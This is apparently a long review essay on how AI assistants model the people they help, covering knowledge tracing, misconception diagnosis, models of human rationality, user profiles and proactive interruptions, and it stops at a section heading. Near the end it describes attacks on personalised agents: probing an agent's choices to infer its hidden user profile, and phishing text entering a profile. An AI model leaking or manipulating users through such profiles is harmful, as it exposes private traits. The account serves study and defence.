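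A thinking partner mostly sees work it has helped with, so it has to keep track of how much help it gave, or sometimes see what the person does alone. Otherwise it could mistake its own competence for the person's. *BEAGLE* (2026), which describes a system that simulates students learning to program, counts a skill as mastered from 0.7 upwards and as partly mastered from 0.3 to 0.7. By those thresholds, Priya's unaided answer would move her to "mastered", but the same answer with help would leave her at "partial".

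The method also has a fourth number, the chance that a student who hadn't mastered the skill learns it from the practice itself. The program adds this in after each answer. Help can change both learning and guessing. *StanBKT* (2026) describes a 2008 study of a reading tutor in which help made students learn faster and also changed how often they guessed correctly. A partner that watched only the assisted answers could easily confuse the two effects. (Whether people lose skills by relying on AI is a separate question.)

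Knowledge tracing covers only part of the table above. It scores Priya's confident wrong answer the same as an honest "I don't know", and its slip rate doesn't rise as noon approaches. Someone also has to divide the subject into skills beforehand, which is easier for school arithmetic than for writing a novel. Newer versions replace the single probability with the internal state of a neural network. They predict answers considerably better, but *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) points out that nobody can directly interpret that state. The cruder, single-probability version may be better for a partner that discusses its estimate with the student.

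### Finding the mistaken belief

If Priya has a misconception, the partner needs to know what she believes instead of the truth. In *WatChat*, Chandra, Collins and colleagues (2024) built a program that infers programmers' misconceptions. In JavaScript, the language that runs on most web pages, adding two empty lists, `[] + []`, produces an empty piece of text. Even experts find this surprising. When a user asks why it happens, the program looks for a mistaken understanding of JavaScript that would lead someone to expect a different result.

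WatChat does this with a modified JavaScript interpreter (a program that runs JavaScript code) that has 32 switches. Each switch introduces one misconception, such as the belief that + joins two lists together. WatChat searches for combinations of switches that would make the user's code produce something other than its real result, preferring the misconceptions that people are most likely to have. There are more than four billion combinations, but the search takes only milliseconds. If several combinations fit equally well, WatChat asks the user which result they expected. It then explains only the steps where the user misunderstands JavaScript.

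For the JavaScript expression `[] + []`, WatChat asks whether the user expected an empty list. If so, it explains that + turns lists into text and joins the text. A user who then wonders why the answer isn't "[][]" learns that lists lose their square brackets when JavaScript converts them to text. A second version covers Git, a system for tracking changes to files. Someone who removes a file from a project with the command `git rm` may be puzzled that it no longer opens. An ordinary error message would report that the file doesn't exist, whereas WatChat explains that the command also deletes the file from the disk.

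In 11 situations, Chandra and colleagues compared WatChat's explanations with those of 25 people and of GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model. The people wrote their explanations as replies to emails from puzzled colleagues.

| Source of explanation | Average length in characters | Explanations with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| WatChat | 297 | 0% |
| People | 272 | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 1,343 | 35% |

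For one JavaScript program, the researchers changed only the result that the colleague had expected. People and WatChat switched to a different explanation, while GPT-4 tended to give the same one, so it had the facts but didn't fit them to the person asking. This difference matters more here than the error rates, because WatChat's explanations come from a correct interpreter and so can't contain false claims, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

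The study did not test whether WatChat's explanations clear up anyone's confusion. WatChat's list of misconceptions was also incomplete. People often explained that Git carries unsaved work over when a user switches to another version of a project, but WatChat didn't, because the corresponding misconception wasn't on its list. Adding it took about ten minutes, but somebody first had to notice that it was missing.

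*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for mathematics that uses a language model to propose misconceptions that could explain what a student said, then keeps and ranks those that best match the conversation. On real dialogues from a tutoring platform, the system worked better than the simpler methods it was compared with, and a model trained on the task outperformed larger commercial ones. This approach makes the list of possible misconceptions longer and more flexible, but a fluent description of a misconception doesn't prove that the student has it.

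It is also hard to tell whether a misconception has gone. *MisconceptDialogue* scored the same tutoring conversations with a language model as judge and by checking whether the student could solve a new problem afterwards. The success rate was 81.3 percent with the first method and 39.2 points lower with the second. Some of that gap may come from how strictly each method marks an answer. Even so, a partner shouldn't assume that someone who says "Oh, I see!" has understood.

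### Doing well with limited time

Adding up percentages is a reasonable shortcut when the changes are small. If the price of a £100 kettle rises by 2 percent and then falls by 2 percent, it ends up at £99.96. Someone with 300 products to get through in one morning would be wise to ignore the missing 4p. The shortcut fails only for large changes, such as the 20 percent that cost Priya £4.

Resource-rationality is the view that people reason about as well as their limited time, memory and attention allow. On this view, a person stops thinking when the likely benefit of further thought no longer justifies the time and effort. Many errors are then predictable, because they occur where a better answer would take too much effort to find. This also suggests that a partner can help without teaching, by making the better answer easier to reach. For example, it could write a spreadsheet formula that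 handles all 300 products.

Most models of people use something simpler, the noisy-choice rule that inverse planning also relies on:

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

As before, β sets how reliably people pick the better action. But *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) explains that the probability of choosing an action depends only on Q(a), the action's true value, and not on how hard that value is to discover.

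They illustrate this with a maze that contains an orange star and a blue star. When both are easy to reach, someone heads for the orange star, so she seems to prefer it. In another maze, the best route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and she goes to the blue star. The two situations are the same under the noisy-choice rule, so the difference could only be due to bad luck or a change of taste. The better explanation is that she didn't look far enough ahead. A partner who realises this can say "start by going right" and leave the rest to her, while one who doesn't might guide her to the blue star even though she prefers the orange one.

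Jacob and colleagues replace β with a budget b, the number of steps of planning a person carries out before acting. The budget is "latent", meaning that nobody observes it directly and the method has to infer it from behaviour:

P(a) = Σ P(b | person) × P(a | goal, b)

The sum runs over all possible budgets, which would in principle mean simulating the person's planning again for each one. The researchers avoid this by using planning methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer, so one run with the largest budget also gives the answer for every smaller budget.

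They tested the idea on three tasks. Accuracy below means how often each method predicted the right next move or, in the colour task, the colour a speaker was describing.

| Task | What a larger budget means | Accuracy with budgets | Accuracy of the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes through mazes | Looking more steps ahead | 44% | 20% |
| Descriptions of colours, players grouped by skill | More rounds of reasoning about the listener | 84.0% | 83.9% |
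| Descriptions of colours, games grouped by difficulty | More rounds of reasoning about the listener | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess moves, players grouped by strength | Examining more positions | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The gain on routes is large, but the travellers were simulated, and they planned in exactly the way the method assumes. On real people's behaviour, the budgets made almost no difference to accuracy and once made it slightly worse. (In chess, the comparison method wasn't the noisy-choice rule but a more specialised one, which adjusts how much a player trusts first impressions.)

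The budgets are more useful than the predictions. In the colour game, a speaker describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out. The weakest players seemed to describe the colour as if the other two weren't there, while stronger ones sometimes allowed for how the listener might misunderstand. In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's strength, the opponent's strength and the time available. A partner can act on this kind of information. If Priya's budget falls whenever a deadline is close, she needs someone to take on some of her work, not another explanation of percentages.

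### How rational do language models think people are?

A general chatbot's predictions about people come from its training, not from a hand-built model of human planning. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that these predictions overestimate how rational people are. The researchers gave five leading models of 2024 thousands of choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $10, and asked which one a person would take. They already had the real choices of at least 15 people for each pair.

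When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. People's actual choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule. No model's predictions correlated above 0.64 with what people chose. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for monkeys, it predicted less rational choices, and these were closer to what people chose.

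"Rational" has a narrow meaning here. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a gamble worth slightly more on average may just dislike risk, which isn't irrational. The important point for a thinking partner is that the models were wrong about what people would do.

A second experiment tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences. Choosing one sweet over a bag of two others suggests a stronger liking for it than taking it when it is the only one on offer. Liu and colleagues had the models judge how strongly each of 47 such choices showed a preference. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. The correlation was 0.87 when the objects were electric shocks, which everyone would rather avoid.

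These results are consistent because psychologists have found that people also interpret each other's choices as almost perfectly rational, although their own are not. The language models appear to have learned how people *think* others behave. Their mistakes may be hard to notice because a human colleague would probably make similar ones. However, Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles, so they could not tell whether the models' errors were larger or smaller than people's.

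Strategy games give a similar result. In a common version of the "guess the number" game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is 33. If everyone works that out, the best guess is 22, and so on down to zero. People usually stop after a step or two of this reasoning. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that models including ChatGPT and Claude overestimated how many steps people would take and lost by playing "too smart". The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to the Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*.

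*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models and 360 people on gambles selected to bring out human departures from the average-payoff rule. Choices by models trained for mathematical reasoning, such as GPT-5.1, had correlations of 0.86 or more with the rule, while people's choices had a correlation of 0.14. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise reports that switching on a model's reasoning brings its choices closer to the economic ideal. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to find out what a person would do. Such models may still judge people accurately, since a model could follow the rule itself and know that people often don't.

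A model may make the same choices as people for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had 12 models choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to pick the premium version when the prompt made the purchase sound like a treat rather than a chore, and people shift in a similar way. In theory, people do this because they care more about quality and less about price when buying a treat. The models showed both changes in only 26 percent of the testable combinations of model and prompt. A thinking partner that predicts a person's choice correctly but for the wrong reason is likely to predict wrongly when the price changes.

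Across a much broader range of tasks, models' answers are slowly getting closer to people's. In *CogGym*, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested 50 models on 258 psychology experiments about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident. On the written experiments, the best model accounted for 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers, while the answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93 percent of the variation in the other half's. The newest models dated from April 2026, and over two years models improved far less on these experiments than on tests of mathematics and coding.

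### Models trained on human choices

Part of the trouble may come from post-training, which teaches a base model, trained only to predict text, to follow instructions and give correct answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well base and post-trained models predict individual people, using nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. The post-trained models did worse in almost every comparison. The effect was small, but it grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This would make sense if base models learn to reproduce people's mistakes and post-training removes that tendency.

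In the same study, adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire answers, made practically no difference to the predictions. This kind of profile may help a user model imitate a population, but it is little help in predicting what one person will do next.

Training on human behaviour works better. In 2025, researchers created Centaur by further training an open language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) on 10.7 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted new participants' behaviour better than the specialised theories psychologists had written for particular experiments. Binz and colleagues found that it also improved predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it hadn't been trained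 on.

Critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people reach their choices. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that two systems can produce the same behaviour even if only one of them thinks. Others suspected that Centaur was continuing a pattern in a participant's choices without using information about the task, because earlier tests had found that it kept most of its accuracy when it was given only the previous choices and not the instructions.

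Oh and Gobet tested the suspicion on smaller models they had trained on the same data. They kept the layout of each experiment but replaced what participants saw and the feedback they got with generic placeholders. This removed about three quarters of what the models had learned, and their performance fell below chance, so the models had been using the content of the task. Larger models were clearly better on unfamiliar experiments, but size mattered little on familiar ones, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur.

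So the shortcut charge looks weak, at least for models of this type, but the objection about mechanism still matters for a thinking partner. A system might predict with 90 percent confidence that Priya will write "back at its old price" without being able to tell whether she has a misconception or is rushing to meet a deadline. Oh and Gobet themselves see such models as a way to measure how predictable behaviour is, not as explanations of it.

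How well a model does a task is a poor guide to how well it predicts people doing the same task. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested small models on a card-sorting game in which the rule changes without warning. The model that scored highest at playing the game predicted people's choices worse than random guessing. Minitaur, a small model trained on Centaur's data, predicted them best. But in another game, about whether to explore an uncertain option, one model was best at both playing and predicting people's choices.

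*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) introduces Chiron, a model trained on a mixture of psychological questionnaires, individual decisions and the overall results of social science experiments. Chiron predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4 percent better than the leading general models, and its errors in estimating the size of experimental effects were at least 82 percent lower. A thinking partner could use a model that is better at reasoning for the conversation, and query a specialised model like Chiron to predict what people tend to do.

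### An early test of whether it helps: Overcooked

Predicting people is useful to a partner only if the predictions improve what the partner does. An influential paper, *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen, fill pots with onions and serve as much soup as they can.

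Programs have become excellent at competitive games by playing against copies of themselves. An opponent's mistake only makes winning easier, whereas in a game where two players share a kitchen, a partner's mistake hurts both, especially if the program's plan depended on the partner making the best possible move.

The researchers trained some agents only with other AI agents, either copies of themselves or a small population of similar ones. They trained another agent with a rough imitation of human players, based on about 16 recorded games per kitchen. The agents trained only with other AI agents did very well together and much worse with simulated humans. One of them used only the top pot, so it stood waiting there while its partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction and kept bumping into partners who didn't.

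With 60 real people, the agent that had trained with imitation humans did better in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in the simulations, probably because real people learned to work around the inflexible agents. The imitation humans were also crude, and predicted real players much less accurately than they predicted simulated ones. An imperfect model of people was still better than assuming that they play like the machine. But a different agent, which planned its moves in detail around the same rough model, got stuck in loops when its simulated partner did something the model had not predicted.

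Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that unpredictable partners of any kind would have made the agent more adaptable. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it some support. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained on many different ways of sharing the work. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher with it than with an expert human partner. For coordinating movements, experience with varied partners may provide much of the benefit of a model of people.

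Training an agent with a varied set of partners can still leave it unprepared for what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained this way ignored the player's preference and added onions to the tomato soup, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had used different methods, but all of them had been trying to make onion soup. The paper therefore recommends including training partners with unusual preferences, even preferences that lower the score.

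## Models of a person built up over weeks and months, and when to speak up

Ruth has a grant application due on Friday. On Monday she tells her AI assistant to keep its answers short, and she repeats this several times during the week. The assistant stores a note that she prefers short answers. Three weeks later she asks it to explain an unfamiliar statistical method, and it gives her two sentences.

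The note could have been right, because for some people wanting short answers is a lasting trait. Ruth may have been tired or anxious that week, which is a current state with no set end. The deadline was a temporary constraint, imposed from outside and with a known end. Or perhaps she did like short answers and has since changed her mind. In that case the note was correct when the assistant wrote it but should now be replaced. Averaging the old and new preferences would give her medium-length answers, which she never wanted.

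Repeated requests for short answers before the deadline don't show whether Ruth has a lasting preference for them or is only in a hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant gives a probability of 0.3 to a lasting preference and 0.7 to the deadline. Requests for short answers that week are equally likely under both explanations, so by Bayes' rule twenty of them leave the probabilities unchanged. A system that only counted requests would be almost certain of a lasting preference by Friday. The first conversation after the deadline is far more informative. Suppose the probability of asking for a full explanation then is 0.1 for someone with a lasting preference and 0.6 for someone who had only been in a hurry. If Ruth asks for one, the probability of a lasting preference falls from 0.3 to 0.07. A long-term user model therefore has to record the circumstances of each observation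 as well as its content.

### From screenshots to statements about a person

Many chatbots with a memory learn only from their own conversations with a user. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can learn from anything a person does on a computer. Its "general user model" is a list of plain English statements, called propositions, each with a confidence score. The system works in five steps.

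1. It observes. When the person types or clicks, the system takes a screenshot, and a model that can process images turns it into text.
2. It audits the observation for privacy. A language model looks up what the list already contains about the person's habits, then considers what kind of information this is, whom it concerns and who would receive it. A bank password should get no further than this.
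3. It proposes. A language model writes down what the observation suggests and why, and gives the statement a confidence from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to run up to 1.
4. It retrieves older propositions on the same subject, with some preference for recent ones.
5. It revises. The language model rewrites the old propositions in the light of the new one and raises or lowers their confidence. A proposition that falls to zero stays on file but no longer turns up in ordinary searches.

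A system that sees a wedding invitation on the screen might record "User is invited to friend's wedding" with a confidence of 1.0, and the more speculative proposition that he needs to buy or rent a suit with a confidence of 0.4. Each proposition also loses relevance at its own rate. The fact that someone is a doctoral student stays relevant much longer than the fact that she is fixing a memory leak.

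The revision step could easily go wrong in a case like Ruth's. In one of the paper's examples, the system has noted that the user looks at ice cream recipes while writing, and then that he sent some to a colleague during a meeting. It merges these two notes, each with a confidence of 6 out of 10, into the claim that ice cream recipes regularly distract him, with a confidence of 10. Two different situations do support a general claim, but if every observation of Ruth comes from the same busy week, merging them will produce a confident statement about her character from what amounts to one piece of evidence.

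In the first test, 18 people each fed their last 200 emails into the system and judged ten of its propositions. They marked 76 percent as true, including all of those with the highest confidence. Shaikh and colleagues also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and stating 50 percent confidence every time would score 0.25. The system scored 0.17. A version that couldn't search its older propositions was nearly as accurate but scored 0.36, so retrieval mainly made the confidence scores more reliable.

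In the second test, five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or of people the researchers knew, ran the system on their own computers for five days. They judged 79 percent of the sampled propositions true, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than assigning 50 percent confidence to every proposition. Shaikh and colleagues describe the propositions as well calibrated in both tests, which seems generous, since assigning every proposition the average success rate would have scored about 0.18 in the first test and 0.17 in the second. Most of the error came from giving true propositions too little confidence. This is safer than overconfidence, but a program that bases decisions on these confidence scores should correct them first.

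The five participants also tried Gumbo, an assistant that uses the model to offer suggestions and carry some of them out. They rated a quarter of its suggestions as strong or excellent, and about a fifth had the right idea but failed in execution. Because the model had recorded that one participant enjoyed planning trips, Gumbo offered a few ideas for a honeymoon and left the planning to them, though it could have written a full itinerary.

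### Looking for motives

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, argue that a system needs more than a record of what people do, because with only that record it will tend to repeat or speed up the behaviour. If a student often has a chatbot do her homework, such a system will offer to do more of it. But if she wants to master the subject and has taken on too many other commitments, she would benefit more from help protecting her study time.

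Their method starts with a list of factual observations from one day. A language model looks for observations that recur or seem to conflict, and writes an "insight" about a motive that could connect them. One observation can support several insights. The method then repeats this step with insights from different days, to separate lasting patterns from those specific to one setting. Each final insight lists its evidence and the contexts where it applies. In one example, a writer asks ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretical, then complains that the result is pretentious. The method infers that she wants to show theoretical sophistication but worries about seeming inaccessible, and it limits this claim to her academic work. A similar label on Ruth's note would have limited it to the week of the deadline.

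Both evaluations were small. In the first, nine people recorded their screens for at least four days, then rated insights and the general user model's propositions on scales from −3 to +3, giving 174 ratings in total. The insights scored much higher for revealing something important about the person (1.17, compared with −0.37) and somewhat lower for accuracy (1.30, compared with 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but nine people are too few to show that the two methods are equally accurate.

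In the second, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed for 35 of their own tasks. Half of the proposals were based on insights and half only on details of the task. On a scale from 1 to 7, the insight-based proposals scored 4.60 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for the others. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. For one student's research presentation, the ordinary proposal was an outline, whereas the insight-based one was a list of questions her committee might ask, which leaves more of the thinking to her. Because the ordinary proposals used only details of the task, the comparison doesn't show whether motives are more useful than plain facts about a person.

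One participant was recorded only during her spring break, and the system treated her behavior that week as typical of her. She said that several of the insights described who she was at that moment, not how she sees herself. The system told another participant that the time he spent cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed about the tension but not with the implication that it was a problem. The high ratings for depth may also be inflated, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of their character as accurate. A good check would be to have participants rate insights about somebody else without knowing it.

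### Deciding when to speak

A system that watches someone work can offer help before anyone asks for it. Gumbo decides whether to do so with a rule that Eric Horvitz, a co-author of the general user model paper, published in 1999. Let p be the probability that the person would find a suggestion useful, and B the benefit if so. A useless interruption has a cost C₁, and staying silent when help was needed has a cost C₂. The system should speak if

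pB − (1 − p)C₁ > −pC₂

which is the same as

p > C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂)

With invented values of 6 for the benefit, 4 for a useless interruption and 2 for a missed opportunity, the system should speak when p is above one third. On the day of Ruth's deadline, a useless interruption might cost 16, and the threshold would rise to two thirds. In Gumbo, a language model estimates all these quantities from the user model. The rule treats each suggestion separately, though, and ten worthwhile suggestions at once are a nuisance. Gumbo's designers had to add a limit of one per minute. (In a group chat, an interruption also affects people who may not want the assistant there at all.)

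The hard part is estimating p from what someone is doing. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, gave 16 employees of a large software company a text editor in which they could create AI partners, each with a role such as finding evidence or challenging an argument. For each partner, the writers chose which events should make the system consider stepping in, and described in words when the partner would be useful, for example when a claim lacked evidence. When a partner stepped in, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking it opened a suggestion, usually phrased as a question. The writer could also ask the partner to write or change the text.

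Over a week of real writing, the partners stepped in 1,100 times. The writers ignored 58 percent of the tags.

| What the writer had just done | Interventions | Ignored | Read for ideas | Asked the partner to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 660 | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| Finished a sentence | 295 | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selected some text | 145 | 35% | 10% | 54% |

Writers pause when they are stuck, but also when they are concentrating or already know what comes next. Selecting a passage is a much clearer sign that they want help with it. Writers ignored many of the tags, but this took little effort because they could just carry on typing, and they still gave the partners an average of 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness. They found questions less intrusive than instructions because a question left the decision to them. But one writer pointed out that a question about a gap doesn't help someone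 who doesn't know what belongs there.

Studies like this are slow and involve watching people closely, so researchers often use simulated users, which are language models that play a person. Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, tested seven models as phone assistants on 143 tasks with simulated users. An assistant might see a half-finished shopping list and a message from a roommate about soap, and propose adding soap to the list. The simulated user accepted 78 percent of the proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the highest rate, and 18 percent of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. But even the two best models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, achieved the user's goal only 42 percent of the time. The makers of both have since released much stronger models.

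Most of Gemma's proposals failed because they came too early. In three quarters of cases the simulated user neither accepted nor rejected the offer but went to find out more first. For example, an assistant that has read a whole email may propose a meeting when the user has seen only the notification and can't judge the proposal until she reads the email. To time an offer well, the assistant has to track what the user knows so far, as well as what she wants. Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't get tired or differ in how readily they trust an assistant, so the acceptance rates may not carry over to real people.

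An assistant can also learn its timing from one person's reactions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that treats engagement with a suggestion as a sign of good timing and a dismissal as a sign of bad timing. Because Coco could avoid every dismissal by staying silent, it also searches its records for times when it said nothing and the person then got stuck or asked for help.

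Shao and colleagues measured timing with an F1 score, which combines the share of offers that people wanted with the share of needs that the assistant detected, and has a maximum of 1. In a simulated test, a language model determined when each of four invented characters would want help. Learning raised the average score from between 0.12 and 0.19 to between 0.35 and 0.48, depending on the model inside Coco. In the version with the highest average, the score rose from 0.04 to 0.52 for a character who liked automation, but stayed at 0.39 for a "learning-oriented" character, who wanted help only when stuck. Of the four, the learning-oriented character is most like someone who wants a thinking partner.

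Ten real people then used Coco for a week, and the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. This version of the score probably overstates Coco's performance, because it counted a missed opportunity only when the person went on to ask for help. The rules that Coco wrote for one of the researchers became more specific during the week. On the second day, the word "TODO" on the screen was enough to prompt an offer of help. By the fifth day, Coco offered help while the researcher was filling in a TODO, but not while they were reading through the document.

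An assistant can also learn from simulated users before it meets real ones. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant on the reactions of 1,000 simulated people, then let it adapt to each real user through simple feedback. The 34 real participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the sessions went on. The training data had separate categories for preferences about timing, subject, the assistant's freedom to act, communication style and how all of these should change with the situation. Ruth's assistant recorded a style preference without the situation it applied to.

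### What models of short encounters leave out

Acceptance rates and F1 scores treat every offer of help as a separate event. In their paper on long-term partnerships, Collins and colleagues describe several things that appear only when people work together for months or years.

Partners' shared vocabulary changes over time. Two programmers who once spent a week on a bug that appeared only on Tuesdays may call any intermittent fault "a Tuesday". Formal models with a fixed set of phrases can't explain where such a word comes from. Collins and colleagues see promise in research on how people invent new concepts, much as programmers build up a library of reusable functions. A coined word would then name an idea that the partners keep needing. So far this work is mostly theoretical or limited to small experiments. A profile of one programmer also has no obvious place for "a Tuesday", because the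 word belongs to the pair.

Models of joint planning also tend to leave out what people want from a partnership besides finishing the job. They usually search for the quickest way to reach one goal, and by that standard the better programmer should always write the difficult code. But the other programmer may want to learn to write it, and may eventually leave if she gets only the dull jobs, because that is unfair. People also keep working together because they enjoy it or like teaching. They expect respect too, which sometimes means letting a colleague finish a slow explanation. Researchers have begun to model some of these considerations, such as whether a game will be fun or how to spare someone embarrassment. Each model covers only a few of them and a small set of possible actions, whereas a real partnership involves many at once.

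Collins and colleagues also think that good partners should be somewhat unpredictable, because they bring different knowledge and challenge each other. A profile built from past behaviour makes an assistant more predictable. If Ruth's assistant offers only the kinds of ideas she has liked before, she will learn less from it even as its suggestions suit her better each month, and it may start to flatter her.

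The paper leaves open whether an AI system can be a partner in the full sense. Human partners may value a collaboration partly because each of them could leave and chooses to stay, whereas an assistant has not chosen to work with Ruth, however well it remembers her.

### Stale profiles, leaks and manipulation

A wrong entry in a profile can keep the assistant from seeing the evidence that would correct it. If the assistant wrongly records that Ruth prefers short answers and always gives her those, she may take her longer questions elsewhere. The assistant will then see only the questions that suit short answers. Shao and colleagues warn that continual learning can reinforce bad patterns and fit a system too closely to temporary behaviour.

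A profile can also leak even if outsiders can't read it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, considered assistants that deal with outsiders on a user's behalf. Suppose an outsider asks such an assistant to suggest a restaurant, without mentioning diet. The assistant avoids places that mainly serve meat, so the user may be vegetarian. The outsider repeats the request, then asks the assistant to arrange catering. If the assistant chooses vegetarian food again, the guess is much more likely to be right. This is inverse planning applied to the assistant, whose choices are evidence about what its profile contains.

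Li and colleagues automated the procedure and scored it on a scale where 1 would mean recovering all of the hidden information without any false claims. With up to 16 follow-up requests, it scored 0.62 in benchmark tests, compared with 0.10 for the best earlier method. On a subset of the tests, the full method, which chooses each request based on the previous answers, scored 0.65, compared with 0.28 for a fixed series of about the same number of requests. On memory services from Google, Amazon and the company Mem0, the method scored 0.50 with at most three requests, compared with 0.18 for the best alternative. The user histories were synthetic, and the researchers tested only facts they knew the services had stored, so these figures don't measure how much leaks in everyday use.

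The most effective of the three defences tested compares each choice with the one the assistant would have made without the profile, and withholds choices that reveal too much. It reduced the score to 0.19 in benchmark tests, but also made the assistant worse at personalised tasks. This trade-off seems hard to avoid completely, since an assistant that books vegetarian restaurants for a vegetarian is bound to reveal something about her.

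Outsiders can manipulate a user's profile or use it to manipulate the user. In the email study, one participant's general user model presented the contents of a phishing message as the participant's own interests, with fairly high confidence. That was an accident, but an attacker could write messages to cause the same error. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if a system knows a person tends to compare herself with her peers, it could show her fewer boastful posts. An advertiser could use the same insight to make her feel that she is falling behind.

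The usual first response is to let people inspect the profile. Gumbo has a page where users can read, add, edit and delete propositions, but participants reacted differently to reading them. One felt understood when she read about her stress over unread messages, another found such statements judgmental, and a third wanted to hide those about his abilities and see only the suggestions. Inspection also requires a profile that people can read. One version of Coco keeps its rules as text, but another stores them only as changes to the numbers inside the model.

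Errors need to be easy to correct when they show up, because few people will search hundreds of entries to find them. Ruth should be able to say "that was only for the deadline" and have the assistant change the note as well as the answer. Shaikh and colleagues also suggest that a system could ask the user to confirm anything that seems out of character, which might have caught the phishing message.

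The simplest way to handle a temporary constraint is to give the note an expiry date. The assistant could have stored "short answers until Friday, because of the grant application" and deleted the note on Saturday. A state such as tiredness has no fixed end, so a note about it should lose weight within hours or days unless new evidence supports it. The assistant should occasionally check even lasting traits, because people change their minds. When someone does, gradually reducing the old note's weight is not enough on its own, because the old preference would still affect answers for weeks alongside the new one.

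Shao and colleagues call for consent that is explicit, informed and revocable, and keep Coco's observations on the user's own device. Local storage protects the raw record, but it wouldn't stop the kind of inference Li and colleagues describe. Consenting once may not be enough either, because two of the five people who tried Gumbo sometimes forgot that it was watching. A profile of one person also contains information about others. Ruth can let an assistant read her messages without the agreement of the people who wrote to her. In the email study, a participant was surprised to find friends named in the propositions.

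## Whether better theory of mind makes a better partner

Many researchers hope that improving theory of mind in AI systems will make them better partners. The argument has three premises:

1. Good help depends on mental states that a partner cannot observe, such as what a person wants and believes.
2. Theory of mind is the ability to infer those states.
3. A system that infers them better will also use what it infers.

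If all three assumptions are true, better theory of mind should lead to better help. The first two hold up fairly well, with some limits. The third, that a system will act on what it has inferred, is the weakest.

### Requests that rest on a mistake

In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a user whose Python program stops because it can't find a package, a bundle of ready-made code. He concludes that the package is missing and asks an AI agent to reinstall it. But he has already installed it, in a different Python environment from the one the program is using. If the agent does as he asks, the error will come back. A better agent would work out what he believes, suspect that he is wrong, and check which environment is active.

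Flawed requests like this are common. Ruan and colleagues judged 47 percent of instructions in records of people working with coding agents to be incomplete or wrong for what the user was trying to achieve. In most of these cases, the conversation contained good evidence that the flaw was related to the user's state of mind, such as something they had assumed or hadn't seen. The agents recognised the problem and adapted only 19 percent of the time.

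The researchers also tested whether giving a model information about the user's mental state improves its help. In invented scenarios, they gave models the user's actual beliefs and background, and the solutions generally improved. Average scores fell for every model when the beliefs and background came from a user in a different scenario, so the improvement depended on having information about the right user, not just more text.

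But some problems that seem to depend on what the user believes can be solved by checking the facts. A competent programmer might check the Python environment first, without considering the user's beliefs at all. Understanding the user matters most when only he has the missing information, such as how formal he wants a letter to be. It also matters when explaining a problem, because a user who isn't told that he has two Python environments will make the same mistake again.

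### What theory-of-mind tests measure

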